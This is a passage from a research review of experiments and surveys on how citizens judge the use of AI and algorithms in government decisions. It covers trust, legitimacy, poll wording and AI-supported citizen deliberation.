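Even the empty reference to regulations raised fairness ratings, by 0.39 points for human decisions and 0.30 for automated ones. An office could apparently improve its ratings a little by adding a sentence that explains nothing, so high ratings are poor evidence that an explanation is good. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports a similar result from a Dutch experiment that used a mock version of a real police system. Every kind of explanation tested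 increased trust among the 717 participants.

### More trust and less control

A good explanation for one applicant does not tell citizens whether the government still controls the system. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr approach this problem through principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone (the principal) hands a task to someone else (the agent) and cannot fully watch how the agent does it. They apply the theory to governments that delegate work to AI, and they identify three sources of trouble:

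- **Assessability** is whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency** is whether the government could take the work back, or has lost the staff and skills to do it.
- **Contestability** is whether people can challenge a decision and have it corrected.

Each of the 1,198 British respondents read three vignettes, about tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment in bail decisions. The human version described how officials do the work now. One AI version described only the benefits of using AI for routine tasks, and three others each added a paragraph about one problem, either poor assessability, dependency or poor contestability.

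When respondents read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but their sense of having lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the text included a paragraph about any of the risks, trust fell below its level in the human version and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of the respondents who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. The pattern was the same for tax, welfare and bail.

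The experiment shows that people can trust a government more and feel less in control of it at the same time, which a single question about acceptance would miss. It is weaker evidence about the effects of AI itself. Only the AI versions promised improvements, so the extra trust may be a response to better service and not to the technology. No version warned that human officials can also be opaque, hard to replace or hard to challenge. The paragraphs about assessability, dependency and contestability had almost identical effects on people's sense of control (5.43, 5.43 and 5.36). In a pre-test with 301 people, each paragraph changed the belief it was meant to change, but the similar results leave open whether the particular risk matters or whether any serious warning would have the same effect.

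### What people bring with them

Wuttke and his co-authors fear "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI for its benefits, citizens gradually learn about the risks, and support falls. In a Norwegian study, however, people who learned more about AI became more favourable to its use. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll, in which citizens read about an issue, discuss it in groups and question experts. The 118 participants met in June or September 2022 and discussed using AI for settling refugees, granting parole and inviting people on sick leave to meetings about returning to work. Compared with a control group of 89, their support rose by between 0.85 and 1.00 points on a seven-point scale, according to the supplementary tables. Support for using AI in parole decisions rose from 3.6 to 4.5,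 which is a move from mild opposition to mild support.

Both results can be right, because the British respondents read a short warning while the Norwegians spent a day on the subject. What people learn and who they learn it from probably matter more than how much they learn. The Norwegian participants were also unusual. About 200 of the roughly 24,000 people in the original sample took part, and 61% of them had higher education, compared with 36% of those who did not take part. People willing to spend a day discussing public administration may be easier to persuade than others.

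People can also misread evidence about performance when it contradicts their attitude to AI. Two survey experiments in Germany tested for motivated reasoning, the tendency to read evidence in a way that protects what one already believes. Respondents saw a small table of results and had to say which of two procedures had done better. When the procedures were labelled "human" and "AI", respondents' attitudes to AI affected whether they answered correctly. Attitudes made no difference in a comparison group that saw the same numbers with neutral labels. In the experiment on parking permits (1,692 respondents), people who saw the "human" and "AI" labels were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to answer correctly if the correct answer strongly suited their attitude, and over 20 points less likely if it strongly contradicted it. The task was hard, since only 52% answered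 the parking question correctly and guessing would give 50%. People may rely on their attitudes more when they cannot work out the numbers, but official evaluations often contain harder tables than these. The large effect of accuracy in the British conjoint experiment, where respondents read a single plain percentage, may therefore overstate what publishing real test results would achieve.

Karpa and Gritsenko's *Does identity matter in legitimacy judgments on algorithmic governance?* reports a Finnish experiment with 2,040 people on automated asylum decisions. Judgments of legitimacy also depended strongly on partisan identity. People reacted sharply against "moral red flags", the paper's term for features of a system that violated the moral expectations of their own political group. A safeguard that reassures one party's voters could therefore put off another's, though partisan identity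 may matter less on issues that divide parties less than asylum does.

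## Studies that ask people to choose who decides

In most of the experiments so far, each participant read about one decider and rated it. Other researchers describe both the human and the algorithm and ask people which they want. The two methods can give opposite results even when everyone answers honestly, because a mean rating reflects how strongly people feel, while a vote counts every preference equally. Suppose 60 of 100 residents rate the bus software 4 out of 5 and the council 3, while the other 40 rate the software 1 and the council 4. The software would win a vote by 60 to 40, but its mean rating would be 2.8, against 3.4 for the council.

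Timing can also matter, because people usually choose a decider before they know the result and often rate it afterwards. Comparing a human with an AI may also change how people see the human. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment on public-sector hiring in which people judged how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI. The researchers randomized the order of the questions, and people who considered AI first could become more critical of the human recruiters. People may therefore judge politicians more favorably when they read only about politicians than when they have just heard about an AI replacement.

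### Dividing money between two players

Chugunova and Luhan (2024) used both methods on the same people in *Ruled by robots*, published in *Public Choice*. They recruited 212 participants, 98% of them students, through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Twenty served as human deciders. The other 192 earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in two grids against the clock) and talent (one puzzle from an intelligence test). Nobody knew yet how many cents each kind of token was worth, so players had reason to care about all three.

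The players then formed pairs, saw what each had earned, and chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. If they disagreed, the decider was chosen at random. The human decider had no stake in the result, was paid a flat €10, and was told to be fair. The algorithm relied on a survey of 506 people in the United Kingdom and Germany about what would be fair in each situation. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed left the tokens where they were and 22% split them equally, so the algorithm had a 76% chance of leaving them and a 22% chance of splitting them equally. Players knew that the algorithm used the views of several hundred people, but not how. They played six rounds with different partners, and only then saw the decisions and rated how fair each one was and how happy they were with it.

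Players chose the algorithm in 63.6% of the 1,152 choices. The published significance test overstates the precision of this result because it treats each player's six choices as independent. But even if every player had made the same choice all six times, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 70%, which is still above 50%.

Chugunova and Luhan expected people to prefer the algorithm only when the human might be biased. To test this, they first had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings, a trivial choice that can lead people to favour others who share their taste. In one version, players and deciders learned one another's picks, and in the other they did not. The share of players who chose the algorithm was almost the same in both versions (63.9% and 63.3%). It was also similar among players who could hope for favours from the human (63.4%) and those who had reason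 to fear a disadvantage (64.6%).

Fear of this particular bias evidently does not explain the majority. But taste in paintings is a weak substitute for party, race or class, and the deciders gained nothing by favouring anyone. The comparison between the two versions could also have missed a difference of five percentage points, or of more than ten if most players kept making the same choice. Players who received the information gave ratings about a third of a point lower on the seven-point scales, so they did notice it.

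Once players had seen the results, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on satisfaction and fairness, after adjustment for how the tokens had been divided. This advantage is less certain than the preference for the algorithm. In the main analysis, the interval for satisfaction runs from about 0.04 to 0.46, and the fairness difference narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. In a larger analysis that added sessions where players could not choose who decided, the advantage shrank to 0.17 for satisfaction and 0.12 for fairness, and neither was significant at that level.

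Inconsistency had a much larger effect. Participants rated a redistribution 1.38 points lower on the fairness scale when it followed no single principle of fairness. Of the algorithm's decisions, 13% were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the human ones, because the algorithm drew its answer for each kind of token separately. The quarter-point gap excludes this effect, so the algorithm as built did worse than the gap suggests, though a better program could avoid the inconsistency.

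The choices and ratings may have disagreed because players compared two procedures when they chose, but judged a particular split when they rated. Chugunova and Luhan also speculate that people give a human credit for good intentions, which an algorithm lacks. Strong feelings in a minority, as in the bus example, probably do not explain the disagreement, because players should then have been happier when they got the decider they had chosen, and this made no detectable difference.

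Most players may also have chosen the algorithm because it reflected the pooled judgement of several hundred people, while the human decider was a single stranger. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that players were avoiding the risk of an eccentric decider, because attitudes to risk had no relation to the choice. But someone can trust a crowd's idea of fairness more than a stranger's without being especially cautious. Adding a third option, such as a human who applies the majority view from the survey, would help to show whether players preferred the algorithm itself or the crowd's judgement.

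#### What a token game can say about politics

Like politics, the game has no correct answer, and people disagree about whether luck, effort and talent deserve reward, as voters do about taxes and benefits. But nobody had elected the human decider or could vote that person out, so players gave up no political influence by choosing the algorithm. They also had a say in who decided, which citizens rarely get when a government office buys software. Respondents in the EU experiment, by contrast, were comparing an algorithm with elected institutions, and they rated an algorithm-only budget below one made by politicians. The game's stakes were also lower than those in politics, since players took home €8.72 on average.

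The result is therefore better evidence about a manager dividing a bonus, the comparison Chugunova and Luhan draw, than about a parliament. Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were also more likely to choose the human, perhaps because they hoped a person would recognise what they had earned. If voters reason the same way, support for an algorithm would depend partly on who expects to gain from it.

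### Sharing influence between humans and AI

A choice between human and algorithm leaves out arrangements that many people might like better than either. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in the United Kingdom on how much weight people think AI should have in public decisions compared with politicians, citizens and human experts. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than any of the three human groups, but they did not want to exclude it. They preferred AI that advises humans to AI that decides by itself. A forced choice would not distinguish someone who would give AI a tenth of the influence from someone who would give it none, because both would choose the human.

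People also dislike giving all the influence to one group of humans. Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025), in *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, found that people want all three groups involved, with different amounts of influence. Some of the resistance to algorithm-only decisions may therefore be resistance to having any single decider.

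The British respondents thought that AI, like human experts, contributed more to output legitimacy than to input or throughput legitimacy. This result compares AI's output with its own input and throughput, so it doesn't contradict the EU experiment, in which the algorithm scored below politicians on output too. In the British study, AI also contributed less to perceived legitimacy than the human groups did, and the EU respondents also rated the algorithm much higher on goal attainment than on input.

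Respondents also considered AI more suitable for decisions that involve little ideology. This may help reconcile the Hamburg majority with the EU result, since dividing a few euros between two students probably involves little ideology, even though redistribution is one of the most ideological subjects in national politics.

### How the wording of polls changes the answer

Polls on AI in government give very different figures. In 2019, IE University in Madrid reported that 25% of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In the university's 2021 survey, about 45% of respondents in Germany and the Netherlands and 65% in Spain supported giving AI seats in parliament.

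Opinion may not have changed that much in two years. The 2021 question asked whether people wanted to reduce the number of national parliamentarians and give those seats to an AI. König (2023) points out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence* that people could have agreed because they wanted a smaller parliament.

König asked 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI, without offering a smaller parliament in exchange. Support fell as the AI's authority rose. Only routine administrative tasks averaged above 3, the neutral midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale, and even AI that helps to prepare political decisions averaged below it. Support was lowest for AI that takes decisions for politicians or stands in elections, with about 10% of respondents scoring 3 or higher on these uses. The samples and answer scales differ from IE University's, but the gap between König's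 10% and IE University's 45% in the same country suggests that the wording mattered a great deal.

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and about "AI or robots" that decide instead of them. Respondents in both countries supported help more than replacement. A press release, Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, reports that 80% of the British respondents opposed replacing MPs, while the Japanese were slightly more open to it. The word "robots" may have lowered support, since a robot in parliament is a stranger idea than software. Answers to the two questions correlated at only 0.5, so a single question about "AI in politics" would combine two rather different attitudes.

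#### Ideas of democracy

König also examined whether people's support for AI depends on what they think democracy should be. The table shows how agreement with five ideas of democracy related to support for AI that replaces politicians.

| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for AI that replaces politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Competing views and continual challenges to those in power | Lower |
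| Populist | Politicians who carry out the one true will of the people | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts who find the best solution | No clear difference |
| Post-democratic | Politicians who govern without bothering citizens | Higher |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Politicians who follow whatever citizens currently want | Higher |

The technocratic result is surprising because political theorists often describe government by AI as a form of technocracy. König suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. People's ideas of democracy hardly affected their support for using AI in administration or as an adviser to politicians, and general optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of that support. These are correlations from a single survey, and the link with liberal democracy was no longer significant when König combined all six uses into one scale.

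König found only a weak link between dissatisfaction with democracy and support for AI, and in the surveys by Pickering and colleagues, people who trusted the government were more accepting of AI. Neither result supports the popular idea that people turn to AI because they are fed up with politicians. Discontent may have had more influence on answers to IE University's question, which included a reduction in the number of politicians.

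### AI candidates, ministers and personal delegates

A few real cases come close to the options that König's respondents liked least. In 2018 an AI ran for mayor in Tama, in western Tokyo. Votes for such a candidate are hard to interpret, because some voters may want government by AI and others may be protesting against the other candidates. Albania has an "AI Minister" called Diella, which AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes as designed to handle public procurement. Comparing bids is closer to administration than to setting priorities, but the title of minister suggests a political office. Researchers could test whether the title matters by describing the same software to one group as a minister and to another as a purchasing tool.

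An AI could also represent one citizen instead of governing everybody. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained language models on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted a person's other choices better than a rule that assumed the person supported everything proposed by the candidate on their side. Such a delegate might address the complaint that algorithms give citizens no voice. But people may not consent to software voting for them, even if it votes as they would have.

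### AI that helps citizens take part

AI can also support discussion among citizens who make the decisions themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested whether this would attract people or put them off. In February 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,850 Germans, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or flagging disruptive behaviour. The descriptions attributed three randomly chosen tasks to AI and the other three to humans.

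When AI rather than humans did the work, the share of respondents willing to take part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, and the share who expected a good-quality discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Among the 761 people who had firmly rejected at least one AI-supported format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. Because everyone read about both AI and humans, the contrast may have made the difference larger than it would be for people who received an ordinary invitation.

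The penalty was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, and smaller among those who saw more benefits or thought AI could have human qualities. General attitudes to technology made no detectable difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who are not. This would be a particular problem for a citizens' assembly on AI policy, because people worried about AI would be more likely to stay away and their views would be underrepresented.

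Unlike people in the German survey, participants in Fulay's experiment on losers' consent used such a system, and they reacted well to part of it. They voted on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage, and then learned that the majority had voted the other way. The researchers invited back people who had given a 45-minute interview to an AI and recruited others who had not. They then chose at random who explored a display of other people's experiences, which included recordings of their voices. AI conducted the interviews, selected the passages and predicted each person's position, but the participants believed that the decisions came from a vote.

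Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also seemed to make them more willing to abide by the result, though that effect was smaller (0.34) and less certain. The comparison group saw little more than the outcome, so a plain explanation from a human might have produced some of the same gains, much as giving individual reasons improved ratings of official letters.

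The gain in trust was much smaller, at about 0.18, for people who had given an interview. Fulay suggests that they felt more invested in the process and were more upset by losing. But the two groups may have differed from the start, because the interviewed people were those who came back for a second session. The interviewed people felt more heard than the others but differed little on most other measures. Their smaller gain matters in practice because a government that collected citizens' experiences would want the display to reassure the people who supplied them. All the participants had also agreed to take part for pay, so the experiment cannot show how many citizens would refuse to talk to an AI interviewer.
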